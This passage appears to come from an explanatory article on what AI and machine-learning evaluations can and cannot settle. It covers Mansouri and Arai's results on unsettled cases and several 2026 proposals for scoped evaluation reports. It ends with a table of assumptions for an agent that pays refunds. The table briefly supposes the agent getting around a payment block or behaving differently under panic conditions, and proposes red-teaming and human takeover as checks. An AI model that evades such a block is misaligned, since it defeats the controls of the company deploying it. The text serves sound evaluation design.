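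Mansouri and Arai applied the definition mostly to chemistry and materials. They grouped compounds by their results on seven toxicity tests, then looked at an eighth, which measures a cell's response to stress. In 97.9% of the groups, some compounds passed the eighth test and others failed it. In a smaller check on eight image classifiers, a median of 22.7% of claims about distorted images could not be settled from a classifier's answers and confidence on clean images.

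They then compared two ways of deciding whether materials had a certain electrical property, given predictions of a different property. Using the predictions to decide every case gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Using them only for the clear cases and measuring the rest cut the error rate to 0.128%. But only 2.46% of cases were clear, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring the answer directly. They estimated that this was worthwhile if a measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

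A correct assumption can settle many cases that the evidence alone cannot. In one artificial dataset, the evidence alone settled 16.1% of cases. Assuming a true mathematical relationship between the measured quantity and a hidden one raised this to 97.0%, with no wrong decisions. The researchers knew the relationship was true because they had built it into the data. An evaluator who assumed a false relationship could have settled just as many cases and got many of them wrong.

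Mansouri and Arai could count the groups that contain both good and bad candidates only because they knew the right action for past cases. An evaluator facing a shift that nobody has seen has no such cases, and can only argue about whether two models with the same record might need different treatment.

Several recent proposals would build these limits into evaluation reports. Mansouri and Arai want a benchmark report to state the action it supports, the share of cases it leaves unsettled and the next measurement to make. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate of reliability as a lower bound together with its assumptions and scope. The scope includes the mix of tasks and the model version, so upgrading the model invalidates the certificate. *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (2026) describes a protocol under which evaluators withhold a claim about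 deployment whenever a required assumption fails. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) would limit each claim about alignment to the level at which researchers collected the evidence, so tests of a model's answers would not by themselves support claims about a whole product.

For an agent that has passed its tests on refunds below $500, such a report might contain the following.

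| Decision | Assumption it needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent pay refunds below $500 | Requests will resemble those in the tests | Compare new requests with the test cases, and mark a sample of the agent's decisions |
| Let it handle every request, with a payment system that blocks refunds above $500 | The agent can't get around the block | Attack the payment system |
| Let it pay refunds of any size | It treats large requests as carefully as small ones | Test large requests |
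| Keep it running during a financial panic | Its conduct doesn't depend on conditions that only a panic produces | Use invented cases, which cover only what their designer thought of |

The company can do most of this checking before release or soon afterwards. For the last decision, it may do better not to rely on the assumption, for instance by agreeing in advance on the request volume at which people will take over from the agent.
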